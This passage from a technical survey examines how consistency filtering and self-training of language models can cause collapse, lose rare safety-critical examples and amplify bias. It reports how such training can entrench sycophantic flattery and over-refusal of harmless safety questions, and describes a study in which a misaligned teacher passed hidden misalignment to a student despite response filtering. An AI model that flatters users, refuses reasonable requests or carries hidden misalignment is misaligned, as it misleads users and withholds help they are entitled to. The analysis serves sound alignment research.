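Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect as a race. In the simplest version of the theory, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

```
z_i = u_i + λ·v
```

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. The shared part could be a general preference for one answer or format. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem where + has probability p is

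```
F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)
```

which is positive when the model favours + and negative when it favours −. With N problems and a learning rate of η, training changes the two parts at the rates

```
u_i:  (η/N) · F_i
v:    η·λ · (average of F over all problems)
```

Suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −. Their pushes on v cancel at first, until chance moves v slightly towards +. Problems that favour + then push harder and those that favour − push less, so v moves further in the same direction. This feedback occurs only while the model is undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, becoming more confident weakens the push, and the imbalance shrinks again.

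The outcome depends on whether the individual problems leave the undecided range before the shared preference, v, grows large enough to flip the minority. Adding problems slows the change in each u_i but not the growth of v, so v has more time to flip the minority.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, the number of problems needed for collapse rose steeply with the model's initial confidence:

| Initial probability of the favoured answer | Problems needed for collapse |
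|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | about 540 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse at any number |

Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below the critical number, but above it accuracy fell to 50% while agreement rose to 99.9%. Doubling the strength of the shared effect cut the critical number to less than a quarter of its previous value.

The finding that confident models escape collapse comes from this simplified system. Ding also trained small Transformer networks to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. Networks designed without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back made them collapse. But in 17 of 42 runs, a confident network collapsed even though the theory predicted it would not. Varied answers don't prove that training is going well. When Ding added a reward for a balanced mix of answers, the network did not give the same answer every time,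 but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task.

Ding did not test any pretrained language models. The comparisons in He et al. fit the theory loosely. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with relatively varied outputs, had reward accuracy near zero by step 200, while a related fine-tuned model with less varied outputs stayed above 80%. But fine-tuning changes much more than confidence, so this comparison can't show that confidence caused the difference.

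### One pass, repeated rounds and online rewards

The collapse experiments mostly used *online* rewards, which are based on the current model's majority answers at every training step. A consistency filter that scores the data once has no such feedback, because the trained model's answers never affect the scores. Huang and colleagues trained PaLM-540B on one set of majority answers and got a large gain in accuracy. The main risk in a single pass is that the model learns the errors already in the majority answers.

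Long training is still unsafe when the votes are fixed in advance. He et al. sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using rewards from those original votes. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero. They deliberately made the test extreme, but it shows that a developer needs to limit the amount of training as well as the number of votes.

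When training is repeated, the model trained in each round produces new votes for the next. The sharpening formula describes this case most directly. Prasad and colleagues ran two such rounds with preference pairs, and single-answer accuracy was still rising at the end of the second. This is encouraging for short runs but is little evidence of what would happen over ten rounds.

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, considers where a similar loop would end. A developer trains a model on a collection of documents, uses the model to remove those that violate a written constitution, and trains a new model on the rest. Since the collection can only shrink, the loop must eventually stop, at which point the latest model removes none of the documents it was trained on.

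Young argues that this could steadily reduce harm. If every round removed half the remaining harmful documents, only 12.5% would be left after three rounds. But if the models never recognised a tenth of the harmful documents, those would survive every round, and the final model's approval of the data would not be evidence that they were gone. Young acknowledges that the process guarantees self-consistency rather than alignment with human values. The proposal includes no experiments and scores documents against a constitution instead of by resampling, but the argument about the end point applies to any filter that only removes examples.

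### Sycophancy, bias and over-refusal

The experiments on collapse used mathematics, science questions and artificial tasks, so their lessons for conduct are inferences. The sharpening formula itself does not depend on the task. In the restaurant example, the model congratulates the investor in seven of eight samples, which is enough to pass a 75% threshold. If those samples reflect its true probabilities, three full rounds with β = 1 would change its replies as follows:

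| Round | Probability of a warning | Samples needed, on average, to see one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 8 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 142 |

This could also make the habit harder to correct later. Reinforcement learning can reward a frank reply only when the model produces one. A developer who noticed the flattery after three rounds would need about 18 times as many samples to find each warning, or would have to supply demonstrations from another source.

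Bias can grow in the same way even when no individual output is wrong. Suppose a model makes the nurse a woman in 70% of its short stories about hospitals. If a filter votes on the nurse's sex and keeps only the stories with the most common answer, three full rounds would raise that share to 98%. A reviewer reading the stories one at a time would find nothing to object to, because the harm is in how often the nurse is a woman across all the stories.

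A filter can even strengthen a response that the model gives less than half the time. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model refuses in three of eight samples. The other five answer but name different products, so a strict test of whether answers mean the same thing splits them into groups of two, two and one. The refusals are then the largest group, at 37.5% of the samples, so the filter selects them. Training on them would make the model refuse a reasonable safety question more often.

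Sycophantic errors are also less likely to cancel across prompts, because congratulating an investor, praising a weak poem and accepting a user's mistaken account of a tax rule all push the model towards agreeing with people. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, rewards that favoured the same kind of response on every prompt, including rewards from a learned reward model, gave measurably worse updates than correct labels. The paper predicts that self-generated labels will fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Sycophantic errors seem at least as likely to be shared.

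High initial confidence may not help here either. Ding's stability result assumes that different problems favour different answers, so their effects on the shared part cancel. If the model leans towards agreement on nearly every prompt, those effects add up from the first training step. Training on flattering replies to investors might then make the model less frank about medicine too.

### When removing bad responses is not enough

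Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that having an outside judge remove visibly bad responses before training can fail as a safeguard when the training signal comes from a misaligned model. They fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of harmful responses, such as bad medical advice, and used it as a teacher. The student started as a copy of the original, well-behaved model.

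In one version, the student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had written. The student still became misaligned. Training might have amplified the occasional bad response, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove misaligned responses before each update. This filter kept 80% to 85% of the responses. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

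Training could transfer some of the teacher's misalignment to another model even when the text was correct mathematics with nothing harmful in it. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to match a misaligned teacher's token probabilities on reference solutions to mathematics problems, its rate of misaligned responses in the tests rose from 6.7% to 21.8%.

This setting differs from consistency filtering because a separate teacher was already misaligned and the filter judged the content of each response instead of its agreement with other samples. The result shows that clean text isn't enough evidence that the data is safe when a model with a hidden flaw supplies the training signal, but it doesn't show that ordinary self-training makes a sound model misaligned. This is most relevant to a developer who uses an earlier or fine-tuned model to score the data.

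The same experiments also worked in reverse. Training a misaligned student with an aligned teacher on harmless prompts, without any filter, brought its behaviour close to the original model's. The case for consistency starts from this finding that a model can pass on good behaviour as well as bad.

### The case for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that a model's preference for answers that fit together can improve its accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

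```
log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + ...
```

where P is the probability under some starting model, which they call the prior. The score resembles the one that Wen and colleagues use to label examples, except that theirs predicts each label from all the others.

Selecting answers for coherence across prompts can favour an answer that is not the most frequent one for a single prompt. In Qiu and colleagues' example, mayonnaise is the choice for burgers in 30% of cases, while mustard and other sauces have 35% each, so a vote on burgers alone would not select mayonnaise. But everyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers also uses it for fries, which makes mayonnaise for both the most likely pair, at 30%. The next most likely pairs have only 17.5% each.

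Their mathematical argument treats coherence as a form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its labelled examples with needlessly complicated rules. If L is the number of bits needed to describe a set of answers under the prior (the negative of its coherence, with logarithms to base 2), then with probability 1 − δ

```
|overall accuracy − accuracy on N labelled examples|
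    ≤ √( (2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )
```

With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, a 100-bit description limits the gap to 32 percentage points, while a 400-bit description limits it only to 63. More coherent answers therefore have a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee requires labelled examples. Without any, Qiu and colleagues rely on the prior having learned enough from its training data, and they present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

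In a test on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly resample its answers with its other answers in the prompt, without changing any weights. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but picking that round would require knowing the correct answers. The method also showed a mild form of the same problem. Early versions occasionally collapsed onto a narrow set of bad answers, which the researchers made less common by drawing half the samples without the accumulated answers.

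For values, Qiu and colleagues suggest using an aligned model as the prior. Deceptive behaviour should be hard for such a model to predict, so it would score poorly. This could make good conduct more uniform, but it assumes the developer already has an aligned model. The researchers warn that even a small mismatch between the prior and the intended values can do unlimited damage to alignment if training optimises coherence too far.

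They also argue that contradictions tend to expose false ideologies. Defenders of slavery, for example, could not reconcile it with universal human rights. But people can resolve that contradiction by rejecting slavery or by denying that the rights are universal, and either choice makes their beliefs more coherent. The resolution a model reaches depends on its initial commitments. A search for coherence can correct an isolated bad judgement when the rest of the model's values are good, but it may spread the bad judgement when they are not.

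Entrenchment is useful when a developer has already established that the usual behaviour is right. Suppose a model refuses to help make a biological weapon in 90% of attempts. One full round of sharpening with β = 1 would reduce its failures from one in ten to about one in 26, and a second round would reduce them to one in 67. But strengthening the refusal can also make the model refuse harmless requests that look suspicious, as happened in Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak training. The developer therefore also has to check similar harmless prompts.

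## Which rare but important examples does the filter remove?

A filter that keeps demonstrations by their reproduction rate removes the ones the model rarely produces. If the model rarely produces a whole category of examples, the filter removes nearly all of it, and average scores may hardly change. In alignment data, the categories at risk include emergencies, exceptions to a rule, refusals the model hasn't yet learned, and minority views. But mislabelled examples also score low, so keeping everything would leave them in the data.

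### How a whole category can vanish

Suppose a gas company trains an assistant to answer questions about bills. In 100 of its 10,000 demonstrations, the customer mentions in passing that the kitchen smells of gas, and the response tells her to leave the house and call the emergency line. The company samples the model eight times on each prompt and keeps a demonstration if at least four samples match it. If the reproduction rate is p, the chance of keeping the demonstration is

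```
Σ (k = 4 to 8)  C(8, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(8 − k)
```

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of eight.

| Reproduction rate | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 |

If the model reproduces the 9,900 billing answers 90% of the time and the 100 gas warnings 10% of the time, the filter keeps about 9,896 billing answers and, on average, 0.5 gas warnings. There is a 60% chance that it removes every gas warning. Taking more samples makes this worse, because a warning survives only if its samples happen to match far more than 10% of the time, which becomes less likely as the number of samples grows. With 100 samples and the same requirement that half of them match, each warning has practically no chance of surviving.

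The filter can still look like a success. Suppose 500 of the billing demonstrations contain mistakes, which the model also reproduces only 10% of the time:

| Demonstrations | Before | After (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Billing, correct | 9,400 | 9,396 |
| Billing, wrong | 500 | 2.5 |
| Gas leak, correct | 100 | 0.5 |
| Share correct | 95% | 99.97% |

Almost all the labels that remain after filtering are correct. A test set with the same mix of prompts would barely show the effect of losing the gas warnings, because gas leaks make up only 1% of it. If the trained model missed every leak instead of nine in ten, its average score would fall by 0.1 points, and better billing answers could easily offset that. Requiring only one match in eight would keep 57 of the gas warnings, but also 285 of the mistakes. The model reproduces both at the same rate, so no threshold can separate them.

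### Which alignment examples score low

Rare examples don't always score low, since a model may answer an unusual question reliably. They score low when the model has learned little about such cases, or when a more common pattern leads it to a different response. Both could happen with the gas leak, because few billing questions mention one and everything else in the prompt is about the bill. Exceptions to a rule have the same problem, since the model has usually seen the rule applied far more often than the exception.

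Refusals score low on consistency where the model's safety training is weakest. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help partly or comply changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, the most common decision made up less than 80% of the runs for 89% of copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests.

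One model refused a request for harmful instructions in only 3 of 20 runs. If a developer wrote a refusal for that prompt, its reproduction rate would be about 15%, and it would have a 2% chance of passing the four-match rule. A refusal that the model already gives every time would always pass. Larsen also found that each model's decisions varied more on the requests it complied with more often. A filter would therefore tend to keep the refusals from which the model learns least.

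Some harmless requests look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Larsen found that a model's decisions were slightly more consistent when a request contained words like "bomb" or "kill" (a correlation of 0.18). The study used only harmful requests, but if the same words also make a model refuse harmless ones, the model will rarely reproduce a demonstration that answers the question, so the filter will probably remove it.

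The filter probably also removes more examples in languages with little training data. *Found in Translation* (2025) compared models' answers in other languages with their answers in English. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the consistency score was 0.59 for languages in Latin script and 0.11 for those in Indic scripts. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) also found markedly lower consistency for lower-resource languages in every model tested, though these languages also differ in script and translation quality. Neither comparison measured consistency across repeated samples of the same prompt. Still, if a developer translated English demonstrations into Tamil and applied one threshold to both languages, the filter would probably remove more of the Tamil examples.

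Filtering by vote share creates a different risk, because it could accept a Tamil answer that conflicts with the model's English answer. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) drew 32 samples per question in each language from Qwen-2.5 7B and found more agreement within a language than between languages.

### Easy questions crowd out hard ones

Experiments on mathematics show this loss in language models, even when an answer key identifies the correct solutions. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) had four older models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, write eight solutions to each training problem. They fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions and repeated the process. Llama2-7B solved only 52.6% of the problems, so the others contributed nothing to its training.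 Compared with the original human-written solutions, the models' data contained fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and more predictable wording. Ding and colleagues call this *tail narrowing*.

They illustrate it with a bell curve whose variance is multiplied by a factor λ when the model samples from it. If λ is 0.8 and each round fits a new curve to the narrowed samples, the variance after four rounds is 0.8⁴, or 41% of the original. The share of outputs more than two original standard deviations from the centre falls from 4.6% to 0.2%, although no single round removes much.

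A consistency filter would be stricter than this loop. With an answer key, the loop keeps a problem if at least one of eight solutions is correct. If the model is right in 10% of samples, that happens 57% of the time. Under the four-match rule, the chance would be 0.5%.

Ding and colleagues then resampled problems that the model solved less than half the time, with or without a hint. For Llama3-8B, the results were:

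| Training data | Samples drawn | Problems solved | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | None | – | 37.3% |
| Eight samples per problem | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 extra samples on hard problems | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Extra samples with the full solution as a hint | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Extra samples with the first steps as a hint | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% |

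The score is the average over three test sets containing the same kinds of problems as the training data. Hints worked better than brute force and needed about a quarter as many samples. But the method that covered the most problems did not score highest, perhaps because models that saw the full solution tended to skip steps. Recovering the rare examples is therefore not enough if the recovered versions are poor.

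In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in a popular public dataset of GPT-3.5 solutions. Its makers had sampled every problem equally often and kept the correct solutions, which left 51.1% of the hardest problems without any new solution. Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling hard problems until they had more correct solutions for those than for easy ones. Compared with equal sampling on a dataset of almost the same size, this raised Llama3-8B's average on six mathematics tests from 35.2% to 39.7%. The gain was only about one point for Llama3-70B and for a model that had already been trained heavily on mathematics. Scores on the easy GSM8K problems fell slightly.

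When Tong and colleagues made sure that equal sampling produced at least one correct solution for every problem, results on the difficult test set barely improved. If the same holds for training on conduct, a single gas warning that survives the filter would teach the assistant very little. The full method also took about 150 million samples and relied on an answer key to recognise the rare correct solutions.

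### What image classifiers lost without rare examples

Older research on image classifiers measured the value of rare examples more directly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They gave each training picture a memorisation score:

```
P(correct label | picture was in the training set)
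− P(correct label | picture was left out)
```

The first term is usually close to 1 because these networks fit nearly all their training data. A high score therefore means that classifiers trained without the picture rarely give its label. This resembles a low reproduction rate, except that the score comes from many trained models instead of many samples from one model.

Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised pictures whose presence in training raised accuracy on a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. Most of those test pictures depended on just one training picture. Removing the influential training pictures, about 2% of the set at most, had these effects:

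| Test pictures | Accuracy with all training data | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the drop in overall accuracy came from those 888 pictures. Feldman and Zhang chose the training pictures for their influence, so a typical rare picture contributes less, and the strongest effects came from near-duplicate photographs. But memorised pictures also mattered on average. On the larger ImageNet dataset, removing the most memorised 32% of the training set lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures.

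In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) studied how accurately a classifier's own labels identify rare classes. They trained FixMatch on ten classes of pictures, the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, with labels for only 10% of the data. It recognised 98.5% of the test pictures in the largest class but only 8.4% of those in the smallest. When it assigned a picture to the smallest class, it was right 97.7% of the time. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so precision was probably lower on the unlabelled data, where many more pictures from large classes could be mislabelled as the smallest.

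CReST uses this caution. After each round, it adds to the labelled set every picture that the classifier assigns to the smallest class, but only about a fifth of those assigned to the largest. In one set of runs, this raised recall on the smallest class from 7.2% to 47.9% and lowered it on each of the four largest classes by between 1.0 and 1.6 points. When all new labels were added regardless of class, repeating the rounds brought no improvement.

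This is encouraging for filters that treat categories differently, but CReST starts with a list of classes and a rough idea of how common each one is. A company that hasn't thought of gas leaks has no gas-leak category to protect.

### When people disagree about values

The filter can remove most examples of a minority view even if the model reproduces the distribution of views perfectly. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations on a disputed question express one view and 20% another, and the model gives the two views in those proportions. The four-match rule keeps 99% of the first group and 6% of the second, so the minority view's share of the data falls from 20% to 1.4%.

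Such disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. People preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. In the cases the researchers read, people most often disagreed about how long or detailed a response should be. They also disagreed about whether to refuse a request, such as one for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

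The original release of one of these datasets, HelpSteer2, left out the pairs with high disagreement. This removes some careless judgements, but also evidence that people are divided. Standard reward models can't easily recover this evidence. When Zhang and colleagues used the size of the reward difference to tell divisive pairs from agreed ones, a standard model scored an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A model that learned the spread of individual judgements scored 0.62.

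A language model acting as judge was no better at recognising when people disagreed. In the first dataset, it chose a winner in 74% of divisive pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge repeated its verdicts, but if it consistently favours the same side, a filter would treat that side as the reliable label.

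Majority rules can also discard responses that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants three responses to each of 107 prompts and let them accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one of them. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

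The study had only 20 participants. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study's main figure therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that the discarded answers reflect coherent cultural views. That claim depends on the participants' written reasons.

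Later training can make this loss worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that optimising a reward may amplify biases in the preference data, which it calls *preference collapse*. A dataset can record a view without endorsing it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that some preferences cannot be learned from data collected in standard ways, but stresses that models need not follow every preference. A developer may have good reason to exclude a minority view that recommends cruelty, but a low reproduction rate isn't one, because it measures how common the view is in the model's outputs, not whether it is defensible.

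### The case for dropping low-scoring examples

Keeping every low-scoring example can make a model worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested this on preference pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times and ranked the pairs by average loss. Training a new model on the easier, lower-loss half instead of all the pairs raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

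Wrong labels don't seem to be the main explanation. In a test on another dataset, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance. This rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but not that half were, since flipping them all would then leave just as many errors. Gao and colleagues think the hard pairs were beyond the models' abilities. In line with this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A threshold chosen on a small model may therefore discard examples that a larger model could use.

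The method ranks pairs by loss instead of resampling consistency, and the tests measured average performance on general requests. These averages can't show whether performance on a rare category got worse, since the gas company's average would also improve after it lost its gas warnings.

Filtering can help even when the metric gives small classes equal weight. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) used a method that trains a model on part of the data and flags examples in the rest whose labels the model would not predict. Results were measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, with every class counted equally. On one noisy dataset, removing the flagged examples raised F1 by 0.013, to a score 0.135 higher than after removing examples at random. But on a dataset called TERRa, the method removed more than a third of the training examples. *Calibration improves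 detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from data cleaned this way.

*TailSFT* (2026) takes the opposite approach and drops the examples that the model has already learned. It records the loss on each example before training, subtracts this from the current loss, and skips the examples that have improved most. If the loss on a billing answer has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 while the loss on a gas warning has fallen only from 2.0 to 1.9, the method skips the billing answer first. This protects rare examples that are slow to learn, but it would also keep examples with wrong labels, which may be slow to learn too.

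### How to tell a rare example from a bad one

Low scores mix good and bad examples in real data. *Oolong* (2025), a test of reasoning over long texts, excluded the items that two models both got wrong, which were at most 0.6% of any dataset. Many of these had clearly wrong labels, but most of the others were just difficult. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) calls this distinction the core problem of data filtering. To make it, a developer needs evidence beyond the score:

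| Reason for the low score | People who label it again without seeing the label | The model after a relevant hint | Effect of training on similar new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but correct | Mostly agree with the label | Often gives the right response | Improves them |
| Too difficult for this model | Agree, if they have the expertise | Still fails | Little or none |
| Wrong label | Mostly disagree with the label | Prefers another response | None, or makes them worse |
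| Disputed values | Disagree with each other | Follows whichever view the hint favours | Depends on whose view the test uses |

These are the expected patterns, but individual examples won't always fit them. For the gas warning, the hint could be an instruction to check each message for signs of danger, like the instruction to be frank in the restaurant example. If the model then tells the customer to leave the house, the demonstration is worth keeping. If the model fails because it lacks a fact, training it to respond "I don't know" may be better, as with the Unknown examples that Gekhman and colleagues relabelled.

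Running a stronger model on the same examples is a check that takes fewer resources. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times on each problem. It dropped problems the weak model solved at least 15 times because they were too easy, and problems the strong model never solved because they might be faulty. If the strong model succeeds where the weak one fails, the label is probably right. If both fail, the label may still be correct, since a strong model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 19% chance of failing all 16 runs. On questions of conduct, both models may also share a habit such as flattery, which would make both fail to reproduce a frank demonstration.

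The most direct test is to train with and without the doubtful examples, as Feldman and Zhang did. Testing each example separately would take thousands of training runs, but testing them as a group takes only two. The gas company could train one model with its 100 gas warnings and one without, then test both models on new messages that mention a leak. It would need to write those messages for the test, because a random sample of 200 customer questions would contain only about two.

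## How strict should the filter be, and what should happen to rejected examples?

How strict the filter should be depends on the kind of training. A moderate threshold has worked best when labels come from a vote. On MATH, for example, requiring four of eight votes beat requiring one or six. Reinforcement learning with an answer key tends to do best on problems of middling difficulty. Strict filtering is most dangerous with demonstrations of conduct, because the model rarely reproduces the examples that would change it. Whatever the threshold, a developer should set rejected examples aside and check some of them instead of deleting them, since a developer can't tell from the score whether an example is wrong, hard or merely rare.

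### Three rules on the same data

The gas company's 10,000 demonstrations show how the main rules differ. With the same reproduction rates as before (90% for correct billing answers, 10% for the rest) and eight samples per prompt, the rules keep on average:

| Rule | Correct billing answers | Wrong billing answers | Gas warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9,400 | 500 | 100 |
| Keep the most consistent (at least 4 of 8 match) | 9,396 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
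| Keep a middle band (2 to 6 of 8 match) | 1,757 | 93 | 19 |
| Keep everything, weighted by reproduction rate | 8,460 | 50 | 10 |

(The last row gives total weights instead of numbers of examples.)

Keeping only the middle band discards four fifths of the data but leaves the proportions unchanged, because rates of 90% and 10% are equally far from the middle. Weighting preserves a tenth of the warnings' influence, 20 times as much as keeping only the most consistent examples.

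None of these rules can separate the wrong answers from the gas warnings. A developer who knows which rare responses are correct can raise their weight instead of lowering it, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) does in mathematics, but that knowledge has to come from an external check.

### Why reinforcement learning favours the middle

The case for a middle band comes from the way reinforcement learning compares responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets a reward r. Its *advantage* is

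```
A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group
```

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share p of the group passes. The average reward is p. The average squared reward is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when every response passes or every response fails. The advantages are

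```
pass:   √((1 − p)/p)
fail:  −√(p/(1 − p))
```

and their average size is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 when half the group passes and 0.6 when a tenth does. If all the responses score alike, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. With eight samples, that happens 43% of the time for a problem the model solves at a rate of 10%, but less than 1% of the time for one it solves half the time.

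*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids these wasted groups through *dynamic sampling*, which draws new problems until the batch is full of ones with at least one right and one wrong answer among 16 samples. Adding this step after several other improvements raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

Narrower bands can help further. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with different limits on the pass rate and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests:

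| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Only one end removed (six versions) | 23.8% to 25.9% |

One version in the last row removed only the problems with no correct answers. Oddly, this lowered the score, even though those problems should contribute almost nothing to training. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since one more correct answer on the smallest test raises the average by 0.7 points. The 0.3 to 0.7 band also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 2.2 points.

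Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the middle. They state that p(1 − p)/(2β²) is a lower limit on how far the best possible model is from the starting model, where β sets the penalty for drifting. This is really an approximation for large β. The exact distance, measured as a KL divergence, is

```
log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β
```

which peaks at a pass rate of 42% when β = 1 and at 10% when β = 0.1. The theory therefore explains why the extremes are useless, but it doesn't show that a pass rate of one half is best.

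Later experiments support a middle band, with some reservations. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medium problems scored only one point higher than one trained on the full set, while one trained on the hardest problems alone scored 11 points lower. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back improvement once accuracy had peaked and required more sampling. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that using a fixed group size discards hard problems the model could learn from, and gives those problems more samples. At a pass rate of 10%, increasing the group from eight to 32 samples cuts the chance of seeing no correct answer from 43% to 3%.

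All of this assumes an external check decides which responses pass. If the reward comes from a majority vote instead, the same formula applies to the vote share. The largest updates then come from prompts where the model is split, which is also where the vote is least reliable.

### Why imitation is different

Reinforcement learning can reward a good response only after the model produces it, whereas imitation learning trains on a response that is supplied. Fine-tuning on that response has the largest effect on wording to which the model gives low probability. A demonstration that matches none of eight samples therefore still provides a training signal, often a strong one, so the variance argument is not a reason to drop it.

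A middle band can still be useful for imitation, but for another reason, which is that very unfamiliar examples may damage other abilities. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this on models that read both images and text. They sampled eight answers to each training example and built equal-sized sets from those the model always, sometimes or never got right. For a 7-billion-parameter model that named objects in pictures, fine-tuning gave these results:

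| Training examples | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy on artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Always right | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| Sometimes right | 85.5% | 58.7% |
| Never right | 85.3% | 43.3% |

Training on the examples the model never got right taught the intended task about as well as training on the medium ones, but it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture by 14 points. On a second task, locating objects in pictures, the same kind of training changed accuracy on two outside tests by only +0.4 and −1.0 points, so the side effects depend on the task.

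For conduct, this suggests testing for side effects before discarding unfamiliar demonstrations. *Vela* (2026) filters imitation data by keeping only tasks on which a model's average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the score on the restaurant prompt were the share of replies that warn the user, it would be 0.125, and this rule would drop the prompt. The slightly wider range in *VeriGraph* (2026), from 0.1 to 0.8, would keep it, though neither lower limit was chosen with flattery in mind.

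### Spending a labelling budget

A low score is a good reason to look for more evidence about an example. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics problems, notes that a pass rate of zero can mean either that a question requires hard reasoning or that it is malformed. Outside checks cost money, so a developer has to decide which examples most need them.

CoAct, the method that Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *COACT*, spends half its budget on low-consistency examples and half on high-consistency ones. As in ScPO, the model samples eight solutions to each problem and a vote chooses the preferred and rejected ones. In each of four rounds, CoAct then buys 300 labels:

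1. It checks the 150 pairs with the lowest vote shares.
2. Among the pairs above the threshold, it checks the 150 whose problems look least like those that earlier checks confirmed, according to the model's internal representations.
3. It trains on the checked pairs, with any wrong labels reversed, and on the remaining pairs above the threshold. It leaves out the unchecked pairs below the threshold.

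It also has the model write new problems based on confirmed examples. In the main experiments, GPT-5 simulated the human checking by supplying labels with access to the correct answers.

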